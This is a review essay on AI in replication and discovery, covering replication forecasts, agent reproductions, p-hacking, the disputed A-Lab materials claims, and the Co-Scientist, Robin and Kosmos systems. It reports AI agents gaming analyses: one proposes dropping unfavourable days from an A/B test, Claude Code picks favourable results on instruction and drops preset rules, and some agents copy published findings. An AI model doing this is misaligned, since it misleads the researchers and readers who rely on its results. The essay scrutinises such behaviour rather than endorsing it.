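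Overconfidence hurts a team's score more. If a team gives 90% to a group of claims and only 60% of them replicate, its score for that group is 0.33, compared with 0.24 if it had said 60%. In round 3, the claims rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. But with only 41 claims, each team's top fifth contained about eight, so some of the apparent decline may be bad luck. The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's machine systems, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

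None of this comes close to replacing a replication. Ranking in the top fifth roughly tripled a claim's odds of replicating in round 2 and less than doubled them in round 3. In the example at the start of this report, a successful replication multiplied the odds that a claim was true by 16. Replicating isn't the same as being true, but the difference between these multipliers is large. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats automated prediction as a workable way to evaluate research. Brian Nosek, the Center's director, told Zimmer that AI "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own".

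The forecasts could already help people choose which published claims to retest. Of the 26 claims in the bottom fifth in round 2, about 17 would fail, compared with about 12 in a random 26. But a forecast contains no new observations, so it can't detect a faulty instrument or an unmeasured confounder unless the paper contains some sign of it. If funders relied on such scores, authors would also have a reason to learn what raises them.

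### Forecasting results in the natural sciences

Predicting whether a known result will replicate is easier than predicting the result itself. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and measurements and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice, numerical or short written answer. Fifteen AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%.

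These percentages are much lower than SCORE's, but guessing answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time and almost never produces the right number. The more important difference is that the experts were better able to tell when their predictions would be right. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought a result couldn't be predicted without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it could. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were.

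A laboratory that skipped the experiments its experts considered predictable would therefore get about one answer in five wrong, or about four in five if it relied on a model's opinion instead. Background facts that experts selected raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, while facts that the models generated themselves often lowered it.

These were leading models at the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Testing newer models on the same questions would be less informative, because models trained after the papers came out could have the answers in their training data.

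### Rerunning the original analysis

Checking reproducibility should suit a machine much better, because the data and code already exist. It is also expensive for people to do. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals.

A randomised experiment tested whether AI helps researchers reproduce and check published social science studies. At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers were assigned to 103 teams. Each team received a study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to pass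 everything through ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Average time to do so | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 82 minutes | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 93 minutes | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 180 minutes | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. The raw difference is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), but the evidence is stronger after adjusting for the teams' skills, software and event (p = 0.006). People may have relied on ChatGPT to find problems that it missed. Participants also had no reward for doing well, since everyone became a co-author.

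The 37% is now out of date. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two newer coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 numbers from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. Given the original code, both agents matched all 72. The test covered only one study, but the AI-led teams in 2024 also had the original code, and most of them failed.

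Agents working without the code were limited mostly by gaps in the paper. When Claude Code had only a description of the methods, it got the direction and significance right for 69% of the numbers but almost never matched the exact figures. Neither the paper nor its supplement described four decisions about the data, including how to treat a value that meant "no answer" in the income question. The agents also exposed a typing error in one of the published tables.

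Matching the published numbers doesn't show that they are right, because rerunning faulty code reproduces the fault. Finding the faults is harder for everyone than matching the numbers. In the 2024 experiment, the average team missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

### Replication by an AI agent

Some earlier benchmarks contained only reproducible papers, so an agent that always reported success would get a perfect score on them. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using 39 claims from SCORE, of which 20 had met the criteria for replication and 19 had not. An agent had to extract the details of the original study, search for new data, register a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim had replicated.

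GPT-5 agreed with the human replicators on 30 of the 39 claims, or 77%. OpenAI's o3 model agreed on 67% and GPT-4o on 62%. GPT-5-mini agreed on 49%, slightly worse than always answering yes. With so few claims, the true rate for GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%.

For the analysis stage, the agent received the human replicators' data and code, so it had nearly everything it needed to get the same answer and was not forecasting. SCORE's human forecasters were right about as often as the agent, on a different set of claims, without seeing any new data. Some of the agents' mistakes arose when they translated code into Python and changed the numbers. GPT-5 also agreed with the human replicators less often when it had to write the code itself.

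Finding new data was much harder. Suitable data existed on the web for 19 of the studies. For 12 of them, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources that the human replicators had used, but it found all of the sources for only three. Most of the remaining claims rested on experiments with volunteers. These models date from 2025 or earlier. A better agent could search the web more effectively, but somebody would still have to recruit new volunteers to repeat those experiments.

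The Center for Open Science is now working on a similar test of robustness, according to its *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026). The test will examine how agents choose among several reasonable analyses of the same data, which is also where being able to run analyses easily can do the most harm.

### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose there is no real effect and an analyst runs n independent tests with a 5% threshold. The chance of at least one false positive is

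1 − 0.95ⁿ

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one test, 23% with five independent tests and 64% with 20. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, running ten tests on each and reporting only the best result reduced the share of positive results that were true from 64% to 22%. With 20 tests, the share falls to about 15%, even if every true hypothesis gives a positive result.

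Analyses of a single dataset usually overlap, so the real chance of a false positive is lower than the formula gives, but it can still be far above 5%. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes staff asking an AI agent whether their version had a significant effect in any seven-day period. A 28-day experiment contains 22 such periods. Four of them don't overlap with each other, so the chance of a false positive is at least 19%, and it would be 68% if all 22 were independent.

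In some sessions the agent itself suggested leaving out days with unfavourable results. Analysts' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone could make, but that limit has largely gone. The company now audits sessions for this kind of search for favourable results.

Testing many relationships and reporting the strongest can produce a false positive even when nobody wants a particular answer. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. It tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). If the dataset had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs and about a 58% chance of at least one result that strong with no real effects, treating the pairs as independent.

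*Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

### One dataset, thousands of AI analysts

Human analysts who get the same data often reach different conclusions, as SCORE's robustness study showed, and so do AI agents. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate but left the other choices to the agent. One dataset was about whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, a question 29 human teams had already analysed. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) used the same dataset and found that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the analyses by AI agents supported the claim.

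Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others to search hard for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

A second AI checked every analysis and rejected a third of them, including 57% of those by agents told to search hard. But the instructions still affected the results of the analyses that passed. An auditor who looks at one analysis at a time can judge whether its methods are sound, but a sound analysis may still be the only one of twenty that gave the desired result.

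Alizadeh and colleagues found the same weakness in newer agents, but in a different place. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex tried 18. With neutral instructions, two Claude Code runs and three Codex runs concluded that immigration does reduce support. The human teams' results were similar, with 8 of 72 reaching that conclusion.

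The researchers then told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose to 18 of 20 for Claude Code but only 5 of 20 for Codex. The estimates hardly changed, but Claude Code drew a different conclusion from them and was less likely to apply a rule set in advance for what would count as support. Ten of its neutral reports had quoted such a rule, compared with two of the later ones.

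This experiment shows that Claude Code selected when instructed to, not that it would select unprompted. When the researchers gave the agents only a strong opinion about immigration, neither the estimates nor the conclusions changed by more than chance would explain. But a researcher who wants a certain answer can give that instruction in one sentence, and readers won't see it unless the researcher publishes the prompt.

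Agents may also share habits. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and found that two versions of the model consistently preferred different methods. If most researchers in a field used one model, their studies could agree partly because they all used the same methods. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies.

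### Preregistration and held-out data

The usual remedy for searching is to preregister a public analysis plan, as SCORE's replication teams did. Another is to hold back part of the data. An analyst might search one half freely, then test only the best result on the other half. If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result in the first half, but that result has only a 5% chance of passing in the second, so the overall chance of a false positive is about 3%. Splitting the data also reduces power. A study with 80% power has only about 51% when it uses half the data.

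Both remedies work only if nobody has already looked at the data. A registration shows when a researcher posted a plan, but not how many analyses an agent had already run on the same data. People could always cheat like this, but it used to take weeks of work, and a colleague might have noticed. Held-out data has a similar weakness, because an agent that checks its ideas against the held-out half 20 times is searching that half too. And if the dataset is public, the model's training data may have included the results. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents repeated the published findings instead of analysing the data.

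A plan also can't list every choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside a fixed list of decisions, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion.

AI does make some remedies easier. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can forget a dataset and repeat its whole search on scrambled data that contains no real effect. If it reports a significant result in 300 of 1,000 such searches, its actual false positive rate is about 30%. *Inference after coding agents* proposes using the code that agents write to estimate and correct for their searching. Agents can also run every reasonable version of an analysis and report the full range of results. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (Jessica, 2026) points out that anyone can now do this for a published paper by asking a coding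 agent. Bertran and colleagues want it to become standard for researchers to report such ranges and publish all their prompts. But a researcher could still publish the prompts from one session and leave out the others.

When an AI model supplies the data, for example by labelling thousands of texts, a researcher could try several models until one gives the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have tried in advance. This also works for other kinds of data if researchers collect it after they register the plan. SCORE's teams did this for 98 papers, but recruiting new participants is the slow and expensive work that automated assessment was supposed to avoid.

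## An autonomous laboratory's claim to have made 41 new materials

An AI agent can reanalyse existing data in minutes, but new data has to come from an experiment. Self-driving laboratories automate experiments too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines such a laboratory as one that autonomously selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments within a defined field. Each result helps determine the next experiment.

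In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days (*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). Other chemists were impressed by the robots but disputed the paper's claims about what had been made.

### From a database entry to a powder

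The A-Lab makes inorganic compounds, such as metal oxides and phosphates, by heating mixed powders until they react. Software picked candidates from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with calculated properties. The candidates were compounds that should be stable but did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard record of known crystals. After further filtering, the researchers kept the compounds whose ingredients they could readily get.

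A machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Other programs then estimated which compounds the product contained. If the target made up more than half of it, the laboratory moved on to the next target. Otherwise, an algorithm used the reactions recorded so far to propose a different recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

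### How an X-ray pattern identifies a compound

In a crystal, one small arrangement of atoms, called the unit cell, repeats in every direction. Layers of atoms scatter X-rays, and the scattered waves reinforce each other only at certain angles:

wavelength = 2 × distance between layers × sin(angle between beam and layers)

A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so a detector that sweeps through the angles records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell. Their heights depend on which atoms are in which positions, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. If the powder is a mixture, its pattern is the sum of its components' patterns.

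Different structures can produce the same powder pattern, so chemists can't simply calculate a structure from the peaks. In the method called Rietveld refinement, they start with a guess. They propose a structure for each compound that might be in the powder and calculate the pattern that the mixture would produce. They then adjust the proportions of the compounds, the dimensions of the unit cells and other details until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining difference is

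misfit = √(sum of w × (measured − calculated)² ÷ sum of w × measured²)

where the sums cover every angle in the scan, and the weight w is larger where the measurement is more precise.

In the A-Lab, a neural network suggested which compounds were present, and a second program did the refinement. This program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for reducing the misfit. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of the same compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

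A low misfit shows that the proposed structure is compatible with the data, but another structure may fit just as well. The misfit also gives little weight to small peaks, which may be the only visible difference between a new compound and a known one. Suppose a scan has three peaks, with heights of 100, 60 and 40, and the proposed structure implies a fourth peak with a height of 3 that isn't there. With equal weights, this error produces a misfit of 3 ÷ √(100² + 60² + 40²), or 2.4%. A correct structure whose tallest peak is off by 5 would have a worse misfit, 4.1%.

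### Order where there may be none

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on social media soon after it appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, the 41 in the original claim and two more that the A-Lab team had made by reheating samples by hand. The team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

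| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was as predicted, but other researchers had already reported it | 3 |

The most common problem was how two metals share positions in a crystal. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, while in a disordered crystal the two metals occupy the same set of positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, because its calculations can't represent a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. If chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, the database may therefore contain an ordered version that appears to be new. Leeman and colleagues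 concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

One of these was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. The predicted ordered form should produce a peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's scan has no such peak. The width of the unit cell also fits a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of mixture chemists had already studied for years. The unit cell is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a mixture the width changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The sample's unit cell was 4.203 ångströms wide, so about 26% of its metal atoms were nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe.

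For other compounds, the scan could not show whether the atoms were ordered or disordered. Tin atoms have 50 electrons and antimony atoms have 51, so exchanging them hardly changes the pattern. The A-Lab team claimed an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony, but chemists had described a disordered version in the 1980s. The A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so they missed the peak at 9.3 degrees that would have revealed ordering in a compound of magnesium, vanadium and copper.

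Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that three compounds probably matched the predictions, but other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

The evidence for that conclusion varies by compound. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and worked out full alternative fits for only some of the 43. For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak is good evidence against the predicted structure. For the tin compound, the pattern fits both versions, and the critics preferred the known one because someone who claims a new material should first rule out known ones. This is sensible, since a known compound is more likely to begin with and an ambiguous scan does little to change that. But for many of the targets, the reanalysis shows only that the A-Lab team hadn't demonstrated a new material, and the robots may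 still have made one.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he presented more data to support the compounds and wrote that the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". He agreed that a human could do a better refinement. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence indicated that the products contained the right ingredients. That doesn't answer the main criticism, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same ingredients.

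*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then refitted the patterns by hand, with reviewers checking the work, and confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and called the other four inconclusive. This lowered the success rate from 71% to 63% (36 out of 57). These 36 compounds are not the same 36 as in the table. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

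In the refitting, the team addressed one of the main criticisms by checking whether known compounds could explain each pattern without the target. But the team still counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the same composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this rule because disorder can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. Many of the samples also contain large amounts of by-products. The 63% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often the A-Lab can make a compound with roughly the requested composition and structure, but not of how often it discovers a new material.

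The old figures still circulate. A summary line in the corrected paper still mentions 41 novel compounds, and *AEGIS* (2026), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory on detecting robot errors, cited 41 out of 58 six months after the correction.

### Running an experiment and judging it

The A-Lab automated the mixing, heating and scanning, but not the judgement of what the scans showed. Before claiming a new compound, a chemist has to consider which known compounds could have formed from the same ingredients, whether they would produce the same peaks, and what further measurement could tell them apart. The refinement program was scored on the misfit, so finding a rival explanation did not improve its score.

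This kind of mistake can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software reported a yield above 50%, so a false identification would have ended the search for a recipe that worked. It would also have added a false reaction to the database that the laboratory used to choose other recipes.

Repeating the scans would have left the same ambiguity, because it came from the method. A different kind of measurement can help. Neutrons, for example, can distinguish some metals that scatter X-rays almost equally, such as nickel and cobalt. Leeman and colleagues also recommend measuring a new material's chemical composition and explicitly comparing ordered and disordered structures.

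Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, raised the same problem about MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials. Microsoft had presented a tantalum chromium oxide as a proof of concept, but the compound made in the laboratory was disordered.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

The A-Lab's robots are fairly reliable at routine work. Szymanski and colleagues ran 2,455 samples through the laboratory over 18 months, and the fault rate averaged about 3.9% and generally fell over time. Some faults were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and others were communication failures. If the 3.9% is a rate per sample, a laboratory that runs 21 samples a day would have a fault on most days. If it applies separately to each of the five automated tasks the team lists, the laboratory would have about four faults a day.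 People also have to refill the powders and clean the sample holders.

Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab now works through the night and does experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and the lab alerts a graduate student, who can often look through its cameras and try to fix the problem from home.

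Other laboratories have formal rules for when to call a person. The software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) recovers from device errors it recognises, but waits for a human if the same unexpected fault occurs twice in a row. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) argues that more autonomy makes reliability more important, since an unnoticed failure can spill materials or damage equipment. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence*, an overview from August 2026, still calls robust recovery from faults immature.

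Better planning software would solve only part of this. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) finds that physical problems cause more failures in autonomous laboratories than slightly poor choices of experiment do. A proposed mixture may clog the dispenser or set too early, chemicals age, and instruments drift out of calibration.

*AEGIS* addresses failures that nobody notices, unlike a jammed rack, which stops the work. If a robot that handles liquids draws up air instead of a chemical, for example, the laboratory may record that the reaction doesn't work, and the planning software may then avoid a good recipe. The AEGIS system checks the robot's instructions for mistakes before a run and monitors the robot during it. Monitoring like this would not have prevented the A-Lab's disputed identifications, because the software could misread the scan even if the robots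 carried out every step correctly.

People therefore still have to confirm the results. The A-Lab's corrected total depends on fits that its own team did by hand. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that self-driving laboratories make it more important to check which compounds are present and whether they are new, and to replicate the results independently.

These checks limit how much an autonomous laboratory can add to testing capacity. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to analyse every sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. They also need to be people who know when to distrust a result. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) worry that young researchers who train in automated laboratories may never get the hands-on experience this takes.

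## AI-generated hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In the A-Lab, robots carried out the software's plans. In the best-known AI scientist projects in biology, people still do the laboratory work, and the software mainly suggests what to test. *Nature* published papers on two such systems in May 2026, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the American non-profit FutureHouse. Both teams describe some of their systems' ideas as validated by experiments.

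Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls the hypotheses largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". A laboratory can do a first test of such a hypothesis in cells fairly quickly, which is probably one reason these systems have results.

### Ranking ideas by tournament

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. Meares (2026), in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, describes how AI agents first propose hypotheses and then debate them, with one agent acting as a peer reviewer. The system compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each one an Elo rating, like a chess player's:

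chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their contests. Each win raises a hypothesis's rating and each loss lowers it, and unexpected results change the rating more. Other agents revise and combine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.

Robin ranks its ideas in much the same way. It proposed 30 drugs for one disease, and a language model judged 300 of the 435 possible pairs. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that about seven of the model's top ten ideas were also in human experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. When shown the same pair again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%.

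The ratings can be consistent and still be wrong, because they reflect a language model's judgment of how convincing an idea is, made without seeing any experiment on it. Some of the agreement with experts was also built in, because FutureHouse had based the model's instructions on experts' choices. Google checked Co-Scientist's ratings on hard science questions with known answers, and the higher-rated answers were right more often. That is mildly encouraging, but it may not hold for hypotheses worth testing, because their answers aren't yet known.

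### Drugs for leukaemia

Google's first medical test of Co-Scientist was on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system looked for existing drugs that might work against the disease. According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), it wrote up its ideas in the style of American grant proposals, and oncologists reviewed them and chose which to test.

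The oncologists picked five drugs already supported by some evidence in leukaemia. Researchers added the drugs to leukaemia cells growing in dishes, and three of the five reduced the cells' survival. The team also tested three candidates for which it knew of no earlier laboratory evidence in this disease. One of these, an experimental compound called KIRA6, worked in three lines of leukaemia cells, although the effective dose varied many-fold between them.

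Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, but a useful drug has to do it at a dose patients can tolerate and without killing too many healthy cells. Google's team partly addressed this by reporting that its candidates worked at concentrations doctors could use. But in a small trial published in 2019, very few leukaemia patients had responded to binimetinib, one of the team's three successful drugs. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reports that the Google team says its leukaemia treatments need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

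### Targets for liver fibrosis

In liver fibrosis, scar tissue builds up in a damaged liver. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenetic modifiers, proteins that affect which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence. The system proposed three of them as targets and suggested existing drugs against each. The laboratory tested these drugs in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells, after using a chemical signal to start the scarring. For comparison, it gave some organoids only the signal and others the signal plus a known inhibitor of it.

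Drugs against two of the three targets reduced the scarring. Google Cloud's summary lists all three targets and then says that laboratory experiments "validated these hypotheses", which a reader would naturally take to mean all three.

Peltz had also picked two targets himself, and drugs against those did not work. This is the closest these projects come to comparing the system with an expert, but the sample is tiny. If two of five targets work, a system that picks three at random will include both working targets three times in ten.

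Another objection is that the idea was not new. Steven O'Reilly, a fibrosis researcher at the British company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. If he is right, the experiment's positive result is more believable because earlier work supports it, but Co-Scientist deserves less credit for the idea.

### Robin and a glaucoma drug

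Robin does more of the process than Co-Scientist, because it also analyses laboratory data and uses the results to propose the next experiments. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin searched 151 papers, listed ten ways the disease might cause damage and ranked experiments for studying them. The top-ranked experiment concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows and digests worn-out pieces of the retina's light-sensing cells. A drug that made this layer swallow more might slow the disease.

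Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose its 30 drugs. FutureHouse's researchers tested the five top-ranked drugs on ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human retinal cells. They gave the cells a drug for an hour, added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them into an acidic compartment, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells got only the drugs' solvent. Y-27632 increased the glow. Robin proposed further drugs, the researchers tested ten of them, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma. Y-27632 and ripasudil block the same enzyme.

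It is unclear how many drugs the team tested. Ghareeb and colleagues describe five in the first round, but Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say ten. The list of drug concentrations in the *Robin* paper has 20 treatments, which would fit ten in each round. Testing that many drugs could easily produce a false positive even if none worked. Ripasudil's result is unlikely to be luck, though, because a related drug, Y-27632, also worked, and an earlier study by other scientists had found that Y-27632 had the same effect in cells from human donors.

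The size of the effect is much less certain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist's analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The 7.5 is in the main text and the 1.75 in a parenthesis. The two analyses were similar except that the human subtracted the background glow. That can't explain the gap, because subtracting the same amount from both groups makes their ratio larger and should have raised the human's figure. More likely, they differed in which cells they counted. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's analyses, which is true of the direction of the effect but hardly of its size.

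Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but the comparison was not fair because the researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive ranking needs more doses and longer exposure.

People made some choices that mattered, although Rodriques and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used the glowing particles because they were easier to get. A drug could brighten these particles by making the cells' compartments more acidic, even if the cells swallowed no more of them. Experts also had to write careful instructions for the data analysis.

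Rodriques and colleagues reported in a May 2026 update that the *Nature* version adds a test in cells taken directly from human retinal tissue. The paper also reports a second drug, KL001, which acts through the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to a person.

| Project | Test system | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with earlier evidence | Leukaemia cell lines | 5 | 3 |
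| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs without it | Leukaemia cell lines | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, fibrosis targets | Liver organoids | 3 | 2 |
| Robin, macular degeneration drugs | Retinal cell line | 15 or 20 | At least 3 |

Six successes in 11 is a high rate for Co-Scientist, but the system and the experts achieved it together. Google Research says that experts guided all three of its biomedical projects. Nobody can tell from these numbers how the rejected ideas would have done, or how many drugs picked at random from the same pool would have passed.

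### A hypothesis that matched unpublished work

Co-Scientist's third project needed no new experiment because a laboratory already had the answer. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study small pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside protein shells. To get into a new cell, a shell needs a tail, which it takes from a virus that infects bacteria. A tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same pieces of DNA turn up in very different species. After years of work, the group had found that this happens because the shells can use tails from many different viruses, and each new tail lets them enter new hosts.

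The group had not published this when it put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later the system returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the group's finding. Penadés was surprised and asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* says the system independently deduced a mechanism that took scientists years to work out.

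This is much like a blind prediction in CASP. The experimenters could not have been influenced by the system's idea, and the system could not look up their conclusion. Ranking the right idea first also matters, because a list of five gives five chances to be right.

However, much of the answer was already public. In 2023 the same group had published a paper showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the researchers gave that paper to Co-Scientist along with the question. The idea that the DNA takes tails from a wider range of viruses is a fairly short step from that finding. The scientists did not make this step at first because they thought a shell could only pick up tails inside the cell where it formed. Penadés replies that the parts of the answer had all been published, but separately, and that the system put them together.

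I think both points are right.

The match is good evidence that Co-Scientist can find an explanation whose parts are already in the literature, but weak evidence that it can do so when a part is missing. It also rests on a single question, written by people who knew the answer. Like CASP, a fair test of hypothesis generators would collect unpublished findings from many laboratories and count the misses as well as the matches.

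### Kosmos and the accuracy of its reports

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, works with existing data instead of proposing experiments. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and the system spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading about 1,500 papers and writing reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three of these reports. The experts did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They counted a statement as accurate if their own analysis or literature search supported it.

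| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The counts are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages and total. A typical report had about 34 of these statements, so about seven would be wrong. The figure for synthesis is rough because it is based on 19 statements. The true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than the others.

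Part of the reason may be that errors compound. If a synthesis combines one analysis with one claim from the literature, and their errors are independent, both will be right only about 70% of the time. Even then, the conclusion drawn from them can be wrong. To reach 58%, Kosmos would have to draw the right conclusion about 82% of the time when both parts were correct.

Kosmos went wrong at the last step in one of the paper's own examples, an analysis of the chemistry of mouse brains that had been cooled to protect them from injury. Like the original researchers, it found that the brains seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but it also ruled out the possibility that they were making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not support this, because the measurements recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain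 was making it. Edison Scientific has also said that Kosmos tends to pursue results that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant.

Readers usually want the synthesis because it interprets the numbers. It is also the hardest part to check, because there is no single calculation to rerun. When the experts called a result "accurate", they mostly meant that it was reproducible or robust, not that anyone had replicated it.

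### Nine hundred and fifty agents

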